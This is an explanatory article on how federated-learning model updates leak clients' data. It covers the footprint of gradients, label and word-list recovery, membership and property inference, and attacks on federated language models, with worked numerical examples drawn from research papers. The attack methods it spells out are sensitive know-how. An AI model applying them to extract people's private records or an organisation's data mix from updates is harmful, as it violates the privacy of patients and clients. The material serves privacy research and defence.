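# Unintended information leakage in federated learning: how model updates reveal properties of clients' data

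## What federated learning shares and who can see it

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many parties, called clients. Each client computes how the shared model should change to fit its own data better and sends this change, called an update, to a server. The server combines the updates to improve the model, then sends the new version to the clients for another round. The raw data never leave the client, but each client computes its update from them, so the update carries information about them, including information the training doesn't need. For example, when several hospitals train a model to detect pneumonia, their updates may also reveal which hospital treats mostly elderly patients. Researchers call this unintended leakage.

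McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed federated learning at Google for phones, which hold photos and typed text that are useful for training but often too private to collect. They argued that an update can never contain more information than the data behind it and will usually contain much less. But they acknowledged in a footnote that if a model's input is a list of which words occur in a text, the non-zero entries of the gradient show exactly which words the user typed. An update can therefore contain less information than the raw data and still reveal a lot. The survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) states that the basic method offers no formal guarantee of privacy.

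Federated learning is widely used. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) lists next-word prediction and emoji suggestion on Android, speech recognition for Apple's Siri, models that hospitals train on medical records, and fraud detection among banks. The phone systems are cross-device federations, and the hospital and bank systems are cross-silo ones. They differ in scale, which matters for privacy. According to *The Federation Strikes Back* (Zhao, Bagchi and colleagues, 2024), a typical round has hundreds to thousands of clients in the cross-device case and five to ten in the cross-silo case.

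Google has changed how it trains models for its Android keyboard. In the system that Daly and colleagues describe, phones upload encrypted training data, and all training takes place inside secure server hardware whose contents the operator cannot read. Leakage through individual updates remains a concern wherever clients still compute and send updates, as in the original design.

### One round of training

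A neural network computes its answers using adjustable numbers called weights. The loss is a number that measures how far the network's answers on some examples are from the correct ones. The gradient has one entry per weight, which gives the rate at which the loss changes with that weight. Moving the weights a small step against the gradient lowers the loss, and the learning rate, η, controls the size of the step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) repeats this on small random batches of examples. Both basic federated protocols build on SGD.

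In FedSGD, the server sends the current weights, wₜ, to the clients taking part in the round. Client k holds nₖ of the n records in the federation. It computes gₖ, the average gradient over its own records, and returns it. The server then takes one step with the average of the gradients, in which each client counts in proportion to its records:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η Σₖ (nₖ/n) gₖ

Zhao and colleagues describe a common variant in which the client uses one batch of its data instead of all of them.

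Suppose three hospitals train a pneumonia detector on chest X-rays. The table uses invented numbers to show a single weight, which starts the round at 0.50. The learning rate is 0.1.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays held | 100 | 300 | 600 |
| Share in the average | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Gradient for this weight | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Value after one local step | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
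| Value after many local steps | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.40 |

The average gradient is 0.1 × 2.0 + 0.3 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.8, so the server moves the weight from 0.50 to 0.42. The weight would have the same value if each hospital took the step itself and the server averaged the results: 0.1 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.42.

This equivalence leads to FedAvg. Clients that send back new weights can take more than one step before doing so. In FedAvg, each client makes several passes over its data in small batches before sending its weights, and the server averages the resulting models with the same shares. With five passes and batches of ten, Hospital A takes 50 steps in a round, Hospital B 150 and Hospital C 300. In the example, the new shared value is 0.1 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.35 + 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.365. McMahan and colleagues wanted to reduce communication, and they needed 10 to 100 times fewer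 rounds than with synchronised SGD. FedAvg also affects privacy, because the server sees a client's weights before and after local training but not the steps between.

### What each party sees

The server has access to the most information. In the plain protocol, it receives each client's update separately in every round and has the model that the client started from. In the example, it receives 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5 and can match each update to the hospital that sent it. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic technique that prevents this by revealing only the sum of the updates to the server.

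A client sees less than the server does. It receives the shared model in each round in which it takes part, and it knows its own contribution, so it can subtract that contribution from the change in the model. The attacks in *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* (Melis, Song and colleagues, 2018) rely on this subtraction. Hospital A sees the weight fall by 0.08, from 0.50 to 0.42. Its own gradient accounts for 0.1 × 0.1 × 2.0 = 0.02 of the fall, and the remaining 0.06 is the combined effect of Hospitals B and C. Hospital A cannot tell from this one figure how much came from each of them, and if it learns something about their data, it may not be able to tell whose data it is. In a federation of two, the remainder is the other client's update, so the source is clear.

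An eavesdropper on the network could in principle read the same messages as the server, but in practice has the weakest position, because designers generally assume that clients and server encrypt their traffic, as the survey *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* (2020) does. Engineers and analysts may see a sequence of intermediate models. In a cross-device system, the final model may reach hundreds of millions of devices, whose owners can then study it.

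How much an observer can learn also depends on whether it interferes. A passive, or honest-but-curious, adversary follows the protocol and only analyses what it receives. An active adversary changes the shared model or its own contributions so that other clients' updates reveal more, but it risks discovery. *TIGER* (2026), a paper on recovering training data from gradients, notes that clients who can audit the model may detect a server that tampers with it. Passive analysis leaves no such trace. *Quantization-Tolerant Gradient Auditing for Active Inference-Attack Detection in Federated Learning* (2026) points out that a passive client's outgoing messages conform to the protocol, so a server that checks the size or direction of updates finds nothing odd. The absence of alarms in a federation therefore doesn't show that nobody is drawing inferences.

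### The kinds of inference

Someone who wants to learn about Hospital B's 300 X-rays could use membership inference to try to find out whether a particular record, such as Ms Novak's X-ray, is among them. *SoK* (Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, 2022), a systematic comparison of such attacks, gives the example of a model trained only on records from patients with an infectious disease, where learning that a person's record is in the data reveals that they have had the disease.

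In property inference, an attacker tries to learn a fact about a batch, or about the client's whole dataset, other than the label that the model is learning. For example, the attacker may try to learn whether the X-rays in a batch came from the intensive-care ward or were all taken with a portable scanner. In distribution inference, the attacker estimates a proportion, such as the share of Hospital B's patients who are over seventy. In reconstruction, or gradient inversion, the attacker tries to recover the X-rays themselves.

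*Analyzing Inference Privacy Risks Through Gradients in Machine Learning* (Li, Koike-Akino and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes property inference from the closely related attribute inference by whether the inferred fact is one of the model's inputs. If an observer works out patients' sex from the gradient, that is attribute inference when the model takes a "sex" column as input, and property inference when the hospital deleted that column before training.

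Researchers use these terms inconsistently. Salem and colleagues, like many others, use "property inference" for attacks that infer statistics of the training distribution. Suri and Evans (2021), in *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks*, prefer "distribution inference" because these attacks target the distribution the records came from, whereas membership inference concerns the records themselves.

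How much this leakage matters depends on who the client is. Domingo-Ferrer (2025), in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, argues that property inference is usually a small privacy risk, since a general fact about a large dataset reveals little about any person in it. That seems right for Hospital B's patients, although the hospital may still want to keep its case mix from competitors. Domingo-Ferrer makes an exception for federated learning when a client's data describe only one or a few people. For example, if the client is a phone holding its owner's health measurements, a property of the dataset is a fact about the owner.

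### How to read the scores

Most studies report an attacker's success as one of two numbers. AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) applies when the attacker gives each batch a score, such as the estimated probability that it comes from intensive care. It is the chance that a random batch with the property scores higher than a random batch without it. For example, if two intensive-care batches score 0.9 and 0.4 and two other batches score 0.6 and 0.2, the intensive-care batch scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0.

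Advantage compares the attacker's success rate, p, with the success rate p* of the best guess that anyone could make without seeing the update:

advantage = (p − p*) / (1 − p*), or 0 if this is negative

The correction for p* is needed because a raw success rate can be high even when the attacker has learned nothing. If 70% of batches do not come from intensive care, an attacker who always guesses "not intensive care" is right 70% of the time, so the advantage is 0. An attacker who is right 85% of the time has an advantage of 0.15 / 0.30 = 0.5. Salem and colleagues give the extreme case of an attribute with only one possible value, which anyone can guess correctly every time.

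Both numbers are averages, and each can be misleading. AUC does not depend on how common the property is, so an attack can score well even when most of its accusations are wrong. Suppose an attack that is good by most standards catches 90% of the batches with some property and raises a false alarm on 10% of the others. If only 10 batches in 10,000 have the property, the attacker makes 9 correct accusations and 999 false ones. A mediocre average can also hide a few people whom the attacker identifies with near certainty. For membership inference, Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the share of true members that the attacker finds at a very low false-alarm rate. If the attacker finds 1% of members at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, then in a test set split evenly between members and non-members, about ten accusations are right for each wrong one, even though 99% of members escape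 notice.

### What "unintended" means

A useful model has to reveal something about its training data. A pneumonia detector, for example, must encode what pneumonia looks like on an X-ray, and anyone who studies the detector can find that out. An observer learning something from the training is therefore not enough to show a privacy problem. Melis and colleagues require, at minimum, that the adversary learn more about the training data than about other members of the same class.

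Melis and colleagues explain unintended leakage with two models. The first is a face recogniser in which each class is one person. If Bob is one of the classes, the model must contain what he looks like, including his glasses. The researchers doubt that a good classifier could hide this or that anyone should want it to. The second model is a gender classifier trained on photographs that include Bob's. If an observer can tell from the updates that Alice appears in some of Bob's photographs, the observer has learned something that the classifier doesn't need and that is true of a subset of the training data but not of any class as a whole. Revealing Bob's glasses would also be unintended leakage in this model because glasses have no correlation with gender, whereas in the face recogniser they are a characteristic feature of the class "Bob".

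Researchers check whether leakage is unintended by measuring the correlation between the inferred property and the label the model learns to predict. Li and colleagues list these correlations for their five datasets, and the distinction is not always clear. In their speech data, the emotion that the model learns to recognise is almost uncorrelated with the speaker's gender (−0.01), so an update that reveals gender is a clear case of unintended leakage. In one of their image datasets, the model learns to recognise smiles and the "private" property is high cheekbones, with a correlation of 0.69. An attacker who infers high cheekbones there may have learned little beyond the label, so a high attack score is weak evidence of a leak.

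Suri and Evans observe that a model is supposed to capture statistical properties of a distribution, which makes it difficult to say when distribution inference, or inferring such properties, is an attack. Federated learning makes the question somewhat easier because the clients have agreed to produce a model of their pooled data. That agreement does not cover revealing how one client's data, such as Hospital B's, differs from the federation's as a whole.

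*Deep Models Under the GAN* (Hitaj, Ateniese and Perez-Cruz, 2017) describes an earlier attack that the condition excludes. One participant uses a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks in which one generates samples and the other evaluates them. The victim holds images of some class *a* and the attacker has none. The attacker uses the current shared model as the evaluator and trains a generator until the model classifies its output as *a*. The attacker then labels these fakes as a different class, *c*, trains on them and uploads the result. When the victim next trains, its local model must separate real examples of *a* from good imitations labelled *c*, so its updates encode finer detail about *a*. The attack produced recognisable digits and faces, and Hitaj and colleagues concluded that collaborative learning was "fundamentally broken".

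Melis and colleagues doubted that this attack reveals the victim's training data. Handwritten nines look alike, and so do photographs of one person, so an image typical of the class will resemble the victim's images whether or not it draws on any of them. When they ran the same kind of attack on a gender classifier, they got a generic female face that didn't reveal whether any specific woman was in the data. They also objected that the attack assumes one participant owns all the examples of a class, and they knew of no real deployment like that.

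These objections are strong about what the pictures prove, but the attack can still do harm. Hitaj and colleagues had themselves written that their results "may or may not be regarded as privacy violations". If the victim holds only the records of cancer patients, the generator will produce imaginary patients who all have cancer, and the attacker learns what kind of records the victim keeps. The condition of Melis and colleagues separates what the task requires from what it does not, but disclosing either can hurt someone.

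Three cases therefore need to be kept apart. The first is information the protocol is meant to use. The pneumonia model will show what pneumonia looks like, and the server needs each hospital's record count for the averaging formula, so Hospital B discloses the size of its archive by design. The second is information that an active adversary manipulates the training to extract, as in the generative attack with its mislabelled fakes. Melis and colleagues also built an active attack, in which the adversary trains its local copy on the property as well as on the main task, so that the shared model learns to separate data with the property from data without it. They note that cryptographers would still call this adversary honest-but-curious, since every message it sends is well formed. It counts as active here because it has changed its own contributions to learn more.

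Unintended leakage in the strict sense occurs even when every client and the server follow the protocol. The passive adversary of Melis and colleagues is an ordinary participant who saves the successive shared models, subtracts its own updates, and compares what is left with gradients it computes on shadow data. Shadow data are the adversary's own examples, which resemble the victim's and are labeled for the property of interest.

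## How a gradient records the data that produced it

Model updates leak information because each entry of a gradient combines a measure of the model's error with a value derived from the training data. When a simple layer is trained on a single record, dividing one part of the gradient by another cancels the error and recovers the record. Recovery becomes gradually less exact with larger batches, deeper layers and longer local training. In many text models, the embedding layer's gradient also reveals which words the client's data contains, without any calculation, because only the rows for those words are nonzero.

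### One record in one layer

A fully connected layer takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a table of weights W and adds a list of numbers b, the biases:

z = Wx + b

Each row of W belongs to one output. The last layer of a classifier has one output per class, and the softmax function turns these outputs into probabilities p that add up to 1. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class.

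The error of an output is the rate at which the loss changes with that output. *Minimal Model Structure Analysis for Input Reconstruction in Federated Learning* (2020) derives it for this loss. It is the predicted probability minus the target y, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class:

eᵢ = pᵢ − yᵢ

The gradient follows from the error. If the weight in row i and column j rises by a tiny amount, output i rises by that amount times xⱼ. If the bias of row i rises by a tiny amount, output i rises by exactly that amount. Therefore:

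gradient of weight Wᵢⱼ = eᵢ × xⱼ

gradient of bias bᵢ = eᵢ

Dividing a row of the weight gradient by the bias gradient of the same row cancels the error and leaves x.

Suppose a clinic's model sorts short notes into "routine" and "urgent" by counting the words "pain", "fever" and "rash". An urgent note mentions pain three times, fever once and rash never, so its input is (3, 1, 0). The model wrongly gives it a probability of 0.8 for routine and 0.2 for urgent. The errors are 0.8 − 0 = 0.8 and 0.2 − 1 = −0.8, and the gradient is:

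| Row | Bias | "pain" | "fever" | "rash" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Urgent | −0.8 | −2.4 | −0.8 | 0 |

Anyone who sees this table can recover the note's word counts, (3, 1, 0), by dividing 2.4, 0.8 and 0 by 0.8. *User-Level Label Leakage from Gradients in Federated Learning* (Wainakh, Ventola and colleagues, 2022) credits Aono and colleagues with the first analysis of this kind, on a simple network and a batch of one record.

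The table also shows the label. A probability lies between 0 and 1, so the error is negative for the correct class and positive for every other class. Here the negative bias gradient shows that the note is urgent. If the classes are diagnoses, the label may be the most sensitive information in the update.

*iDLG* (2020) turned the sign into a rule for extracting labels and described it as 100% accurate, but *Towards Eliminating Hard Label Constraints in Gradient Inversion Attacks* (2024) found in experiments that it is not. The formula shows two ways it can fail. An observer who reads the sign from the weights instead of the biases can get it wrong when the layer's input contains negative numbers, because these flip the sign of the product. The rule can also fail when developers train with softened targets, such as 0.9 and 0.1 instead of 1 and 0. A wrong class with a predicted probability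 of 0.05 then has an error of 0.05 − 0.1 = −0.05 and looks like a correct one.

The division also requires a nonzero bias gradient. *Cutting Through Privacy* (2025) explains this condition for ReLU, a common function that replaces negative outputs with zero. A record that leaves an output at zero contributes nothing to the corresponding row of the gradient, so there is nothing to divide.

A designer can also leave out the biases, which prevents the division but hides little. In the example, an observer can still tell from the row (2.4, 0.8, 0) that the note mentions pain three times as often as fever and never mentions rash. Only the scale is missing, and someone who knows the model can search for the scale at which its prediction would produce the observed error. *Towards Eliminating Hard Label Constraints in Gradient Inversion Attacks* recovers the input to a last layer that has no biases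 by first working out the label.

### A batch mixes its records

Clients normally average the gradient over a batch. Suppose the clinic's batch also contains a routine note with two mentions of fever and one of rash, so that its input is (0, 2, 1). The model gives it 0.6 for routine and 0.4 for urgent, and the errors are −0.4 and 0.4. The "routine" row of the gradient is then:

| | Bias | "pain" | "fever" | "rash" |
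|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent note | 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Routine note | −0.4 | 0 | −0.8 | −0.4 |
| Average | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Average divided by its bias entry | 1 | 6 | 0 | −1 |

The division now gives (6, 0, −1), which matches neither note and can't be a set of word counts because one entry is negative. *ARES* (2026) shows that the result is always a weighted average of the inputs, with each record weighted by its share of the total error. Here the errors are 0.8 and −0.4, which sum to 0.4, so the weights are 0.8/0.4 = 2 and −0.4/0.4 = −1, and 2 × (3, 1, 0) − (0, 2, 1) = (6, 0, −1). Because errors can have opposite signs, the weighted average can lie far outside the data.

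Averaging also weakens the label rule. The two bias gradients are now 0.2 and −0.2, so only "urgent" has a negative entry, although the batch contains both classes. Wainakh and colleagues prove that a class is still certain to be in the batch if its weight gradients add up to a negative number and the layer's inputs are never negative. A positive sum doesn't show whether the class is present. They also use the size of the sum as a hint to how many records the class has.

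A mixture still restricts what the inputs can have been. With two classes, the errors of each record cancel out, so the "urgent" row is the mirror image of the "routine" row and adds nothing. A layer with more outputs generally mixes the records in different proportions in each row. Two different mixtures of the two notes determine the plane in which both notes lie, which consists of all the points where

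pain − 3 × fever + 6 × rash = 0

The urgent note gives 3 − 3 + 0 = 0 and the routine note gives 0 − 6 + 6 = 0. A note with the counts (2, 1, 1) gives 2 − 3 + 6 = 5, so an observer can rule out that it was in the batch. The test can wrongly accept a note that was not in the batch, such as one with the counts (3, 3, 1), the sum of the two real notes' counts.

Such accidents become very unlikely when the input has hundreds or thousands of numbers instead of three. *DAGER* (2024), a paper on recovering text from gradients, proves that the inputs and the gradient span the same space if there are fewer inputs than numbers in each input and no input's error is a linear combination of the others' errors. A random vector then has zero probability of falling in that space. Because computers round numbers, the method accepts any candidate whose distance from the space is below a small threshold.

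### Features instead of records

The formula holds for a fully connected layer anywhere in a network. In a hidden layer, x is the list of numbers, called features, that the layers below computed from the client's record, and the error comes from the layers above. *Inverting Gradients* (2020) proves that, subject to a technical condition, anyone can compute the input of a fully connected layer from the gradient, whatever layers come before or after it. If every layer in the network is fully connected, *Minimal Model Structure Analysis for Input Reconstruction in Federated Learning* shows that one unit with a bias in the first hidden layer is enough to recover a lone record, however deep the network is.

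Image classifiers typically start with convolutional layers and end with fully connected ones. Dividing a fully connected layer's weight gradient by its bias gradient therefore recovers a photograph's features rather than its pixels, and these features can describe more than the label.

In a convolutional layer, the gradient from even one record mixes patches of the input, because the layer slides a small set of weights, called a filter, across the image and applies the same weights at every position. For example, a filter with two weights sliding along the input (3, 1, 0) covers the patch (3, 1) and then the patch (1, 0). If the errors at these positions are 0.5 and 0.3, the weight gradient is 0.5 × (3, 1) + 0.3 × (1, 0) = (1.8, 0.5) and the bias gradient is 0.8. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives (2.25, 0.625), a blend of the two patches. *Analysing Training-Data Leakage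 from Gradients through Linear Systems and Gradient Matching* (2022) identifies this weight sharing as the reason the simple solution exists only for fully connected layers.

Neighbouring layers can supply information missing from a convolutional layer's gradient. *R-CONV* (2024) covers a network with one convolutional layer followed by a fully connected one. The fully connected layer's gradient reveals both its input, which comes from the convolutional layer, and how the loss changes with that input. Once these are known, the filter's gradient gives a set of equations for the image.

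### Several local steps

Under FedAvg, the server receives only the total change in the weights after many local steps. How this affects the division depends on the layer.

Suppose a client takes several plain SGD steps on one record x with learning rate η. In the first layer, each step changes a row of weights by −η × error × x and its bias by −η × error. The error differs from step to step but x does not, so dividing the row's total change by the bias's total change cancels η and gives x exactly. With several records, the totals are still a mixture of the inputs, but the proportions depend on errors from intermediate models that the server never receives. In hidden layers, these relations are only approximate, because the layers below are also training and each record's features shift between steps.

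The approximation should be good when the weights move little, and the measurements in *DAGER* fit this. The client trained GPT-2, a language model, on 16 film reviews in batches of four. ROUGE-1 measures the overlap between recovered and original words, with 100 for a perfect match. At a learning rate of 0.0001, the ROUGE-1 score was 98.4 after two passes over the data and 96.0 after twenty. At five times that rate, it was 84.2 after ten passes.

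Du, Hu and colleagues (2024) prove in *SoK: On Gradient Leakage in Federated Learning* that reconstruction becomes harder as local steps increase, and conclude that such attacks pose a limited threat in practice. Fine-tuning a language model, however, changes the model so little at each step that the difficulty may increase only slightly. Similarly, Wainakh and colleagues found that their method for recovering labels was more effective under FedSGD on untrained models but still a serious threat under FedAvg.

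An optimiser that rescales the update disturbs the relation more. In *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients During Federated Learning*, Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026) recovered 100 of 128 sentences from the combined update of four clients when the server averaged gradients. They recovered none when the server used Adam, which divides each entry by a measure of its recent size. They warn that a method designed for Adam might still succeed.

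### Embedding rows and the word list

The first layer of a text model is an embedding, a table with one row of numbers for each word in the vocabulary. (Modern models use tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) The model looks up a word's row to turn the word into numbers it can calculate with.

Looking up a word's row in the embedding table is the same as multiplying the table by a list that has a 1 at the word's position and 0 everywhere else. The gradient is the error times this input, so it is zero in every row except the word's. If a client's batch contains 30 different words from a vocabulary of 10,000, then 30 rows of the gradient are non-zero and 9,970 are zero. An observer who knows which row belongs to which word can tell which words the batch contained. Melis and colleagues point out that the same holds for any input made of discrete items, such as the places a person has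 visited.

Unlike division, this works on a batch of any size, because the non-zero rows of the embedding gradient are those of all the words in the batch. Plain SGD never changes the row of an unused word, so after a round of FedAvg, the non-zero rows of the client's update correspond to all the words it trained on in that round.

The list does not show the order of the words, which record each word came from or how often it occurred. In *Recovering Private Text in Federated Learning of Language Models*, Gupta, Gao and colleagues (2022) give the example of a two-sentence batch that yields "Let", "The", "cat", "chases", "dogs", "lie", "mouse", "sleeping", "the" and a full stop. They also find the length of the longest sentence from a similar table, which has one row for each position in a text.

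### The 2019 membership test

Melis and colleagues used the word list to test for membership. They recorded the list from every round of training and inferred that the client had trained on a text if all of its words appeared in the list from a single round.

The experiments used reviews of health-care providers from Yelp, with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, and check-ins from the location app FourSquare, with 30,000 places. Two parties, each with half of the data, trained together for 3,000 rounds. Because there were only two, the adversary could isolate the other party's update. Precision is the share of the adversary's positive guesses that were correct.

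| Yelp reviews per batch | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision on Yelp | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| **FourSquare users per batch** | **100** | **200** | **500** | **1,000** | **2,000** |
| Precision on FourSquare | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.62 |

Recall, the share of true members that the test finds, was 1 throughout, but this is not a sign of the test's strength. The method guarantees it, because the words of a text must appear in the list of the round that used it.

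All of the errors are false positives, and they become more common as batch size grows because a longer list of words is more likely to include all those in a text the client never had. Short texts made of common words are the most likely to be wrongly matched, and each additional round gives them another chance to match. In a test with equal numbers of members and non-members, labeling every text a member would give a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so a precision of 0.62 would be only a modest improvement on having no information.

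The result comes from the models of its time, which were small and had a separate embedding table that every client trained. The word list is just as accurate for current models that still have such a table. Shrikanth and colleagues identified 866 of the 921 distinct tokens in four clients' text, with no false positives, from the clients' combined updates to Pythia-160M, a small language model of this design. However, many models now use the embedding table in a way that makes the list unreliable.

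### Tied embeddings

A language model that predicts the next word has a second table at its output, also with one row per word. The model multiplies each row by the features h of the text so far to get that word's score, so the output layer is a classifier with one class per word. Softmax gives every word some probability, so every word has a non-zero error, and the gradient of each word's row is its error times h.

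If the input and output tables are separate, only the output table has a gradient full of non-zero rows, and the input table's gradient still reveals which words the client's data contains. A tied model uses one table for both input and output, so that table's gradient is the sum of the two contributions. Suppose such a model has a vocabulary of four words, reads "cat" and should predict "sat". It gives "cat", "dog", "mat" and "sat" the probabilities 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4. The features are h = (1, 2), and reading "cat" contributes (0.5, −0.3) to the gradient of the "cat" row.

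| Word | Input side | Output side | Tied row |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (0.5, −0.3) | 0.1 × h = (0.1, 0.2) | (0.6, −0.1) |
| dog | (0, 0) | 0.3 × h = (0.3, 0.6) | (0.3, 0.6) |
| mat | (0, 0) | 0.2 × h = (0.2, 0.4) | (0.2, 0.4) |
| sat | (0, 0) | −0.6 × h = (−0.6, −1.2) | (−0.6, −1.2) |

Every tied row is non-zero, and the row for "dog", which never occurred, is larger than the row for "cat", which did. The directions of the rows still reveal which words occurred. The rows for "dog", "mat" and "sat" are all multiples of h, and only the row for "cat" points elsewhere, which marks "cat" as an input. The row for "sat" points the opposite way from the rows for "dog" and "mat", which marks "sat" as the word to be predicted, by the label rule with words as the classes.

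A real batch contains hundreds of such predictions, each with its own hidden state h, and they are much harder to separate. Shrikanth and colleagues tried to do so with GPT-2, which uses the same matrix for its input and output embeddings. They took the 4,096 rows with the largest gradients and solved for each row's input contribution. These candidates included 875 of the 906 tokens in the text, but only about one candidate in five was correct. The list still excluded more than nine-tenths of GPT-2's vocabulary of roughly 50,000 tokens.

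Gupta and colleagues reported a word list for GPT-2 with no wrong or missing tokens. That is possible only if the observer sees the input's contribution to the gradient separately, so their result applies to an untied model.

Phones need small models, and tying the input and output word tables saves space. *Federated Evaluation of On-device Personalization* (2019) describes a next-word model for phone keyboards with 1.4 million weights. Its tied table has 10,000 rows of 96 numbers, so a separate output table would have added 960,000 weights. *Efficient Language Model Architectures for Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2024) reports live training on English-language keyboards with tied models of 9 and 11 million weights. Models trained across phones are therefore less likely to expose a clean word list than the research models used to test many attacks.

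### Frozen embeddings

Gupta and colleagues proposed a simpler remedy, freezing the embedding table so that clients neither train it nor send a gradient for it. An attacker then can't read words from the gradient's non-zero rows. How much freezing harms the model's predictions depends on whether it has already been trained. When GPT-2 trained from scratch on Wikipedia text, freezing raised its perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, from 27.31 to 118.69, making the model nearly useless. When training started from the published GPT-2, perplexity rose only from 11.40 to 11.48.

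Freezing only the input table of an untied model would not be enough to hide a text's words. The model also has to predict almost all of them, so the gradients of the output rows would still carry traces of them.

Even with both tables frozen, the next trainable layer still has a gradient. The attack in *DAGER* uses no embedding gradient and starts from the first attention layer, which combines the vectors of the words in a text and begins with multiplications of the form Wx. This layer's gradient confines its inputs to a small space, as in the example of the two notes. The server knows the embedding table, so it can check every word in the vocabulary to see whether its vector lies in that space.

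In a test on GPT-2 with a batch of 32 sentences (391 tokens), the gradient of the first attention layer narrowed the possible opening words from about 50,000 to fewer than 300, and the gradient of the second left exactly the 32 correct ones. The method fails when the tokens outnumber the entries in each vector, because every word then passes the check. With 128 film reviews in a batch, it recovered nothing from GPT-2, whose vectors have 768 entries, and nearly everything from LLaMa-2, whose vectors have 4,096. *TIGER* uses the same space but, instead of searching the vocabulary, adjusts made-up word vectors until they fit.

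Many current systems freeze almost the entire model, and clients train only adapters, which are small modules inserted into it. This greatly reduces what clients need to send. *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that an adapter placed directly after the frozen embedding layer still reveals which words the client's text contains. The server passes every word in the vocabulary through the frozen layer and checks whether the result matches an input of the adapter. The attack does not directly apply to other ways of training a small part of a model.

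Membership tests have improved in the same way. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Efficient Membership Inference Attacks against Federated Large Language Models*, agree that words can't be read off the embeddings' gradient when the embeddings are frozen. Their test instead computes the features that a candidate text would send into an adapter and measures how far these lie from the space spanned by the adapter's gradient. They tested four language models on four text collections, with 30 clients and batches of 16. The test's AUC was at or near 1.0 in most cases and always higher than that of seven earlier tests.

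The test needs only one round and no shadow data, whereas the 2019 word-list test collected lists over thousands of rounds. But the single-round test assumes that the server receives each client's gradient separately. Deng and colleagues used only 100 non-members per evaluation, too few to measure the test's performance at false-alarm rates below 1%.

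## Why updates carry properties the task does not need

A gender classifier does not need to detect sunglasses, but when Melis and colleagues trained one on face photographs, they could tell from its updates which batches showed people wearing sunglasses, with an AUC of 1.0. The correlation between sunglasses and gender in the photographs was only −0.025, so the gender labels did not reveal which batches these were.

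Researchers offer two explanations, one for each factor in the gradient. The first is that the features inside a network describe far more than the label. The second is that the error is larger for the kinds of data the model handles badly.

### Features that the task ignores

Suppose the last layer of a gender classifier receives two features from the layers below. One responds to the shape of the jaw and the other to a dark band across the eyes. The dark band does not help predict gender, so the weight on that feature is zero. A man in sunglasses has the features (2, 3), and the model gives a probability of 0.7 that he is male. The error of the "male" output is 0.7 − 1 = −0.3, and its row of the gradient is −0.3 × (2, 3) = (−0.6, −0.9). Without the sunglasses, his features are (2, 0) and the row is (−0.6, 0).

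If a classifier gives a feature zero weight, its prediction is the same whether or not the feature is present. The gradient still differs, because each entry is the error times the corresponding feature value. A feature that the classifier ignores therefore still leaves a trace in the update.

Melis and colleagues examined the layers of a gender classifier with t-SNE, which plots long lists of numbers as points on a plane and keeps similar lists close together. Each point represented one photograph's features at one layer. The points grouped by race in the lower layers and by gender only near the output. The plots do not measure how strong the grouping is or how much of it came from training. Skin tone is already visible in the pixels, so a layer that passed the picture on almost unchanged would show it too.

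In *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, Song and Shmatikov (2019) used the term "overlearning" for when a model trained for a simple objective also learns to recognise things that are neither part of the objective nor correlated with it. They trained a second classifier to predict an attribute from the features in the last layer before the output of already trained networks.

| Task of the network | Attribute inferred | Best guess without the features | Accuracy with the features |
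|---|---|---|---|
| Gender of a face | Race | 42.5% | 62.2% |
| Gender of a face | Which of 500 people | 1.4% | 33.7% |
| Indoor or outdoor scene | Which of 365 kinds of scene | 1.4% | 31.0% |
| Patient's mortality risk | Age, in nine bands | 16.0% | 32.5% |

Knowing someone's gender roughly halves the list of 500 candidates, which comes nowhere near explaining the rise from 1.4% to 33.7%.

The features also separated groups that were absent from the network's training data. Song and Shmatikov trained gender classifiers on faces of a single race, then used the classifiers' features to infer race in test images of four races. Accuracy was between 60.8% and 62.0%, almost the same as for the classifier trained on all four races.

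Two further experiments by Song and Shmatikov suggest that training does create some of this ability. In the first, they reused the lower layers of a gender classifier to build a model that identifies people, using 2% to 10% as much data as the original training set. It was 7 to 15 percentage points more accurate than a model trained from scratch on the same small set. On medical records, the same procedure gave no consistent gain. In the second, they compared a network trained to predict gender with one trained to predict race or identity. Their lower layers had very similar features, and the similarity appeared early in training.

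Song and Shmatikov conjecture that varied data push a network towards general features. They trained one gender classifier on photographs of 50 people and another on the same number of photographs of 500 people. The first classifier's features stayed closer to their random starting values.

Song and Shmatikov's experiments examine the features of trained networks, not updates. But gradients are computed by multiplying errors by features, so whatever a classifier can infer from the features may also be detectable in the gradients. They present overlearning as part of the explanation for the leaks that Melis and colleagues found.

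### Leakage without overfitting

Updates can reveal properties of a client's data even when the model does not overfit, that is, when it does not fit its training examples much better than new ones. Overfitting helps with membership inference because the model then behaves differently on its training records than on others, but *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017) shows that overfitting is sufficient for an attack, not necessary. Property inference does not depend on that difference, since the client trains on batches with the property and on batches without it.

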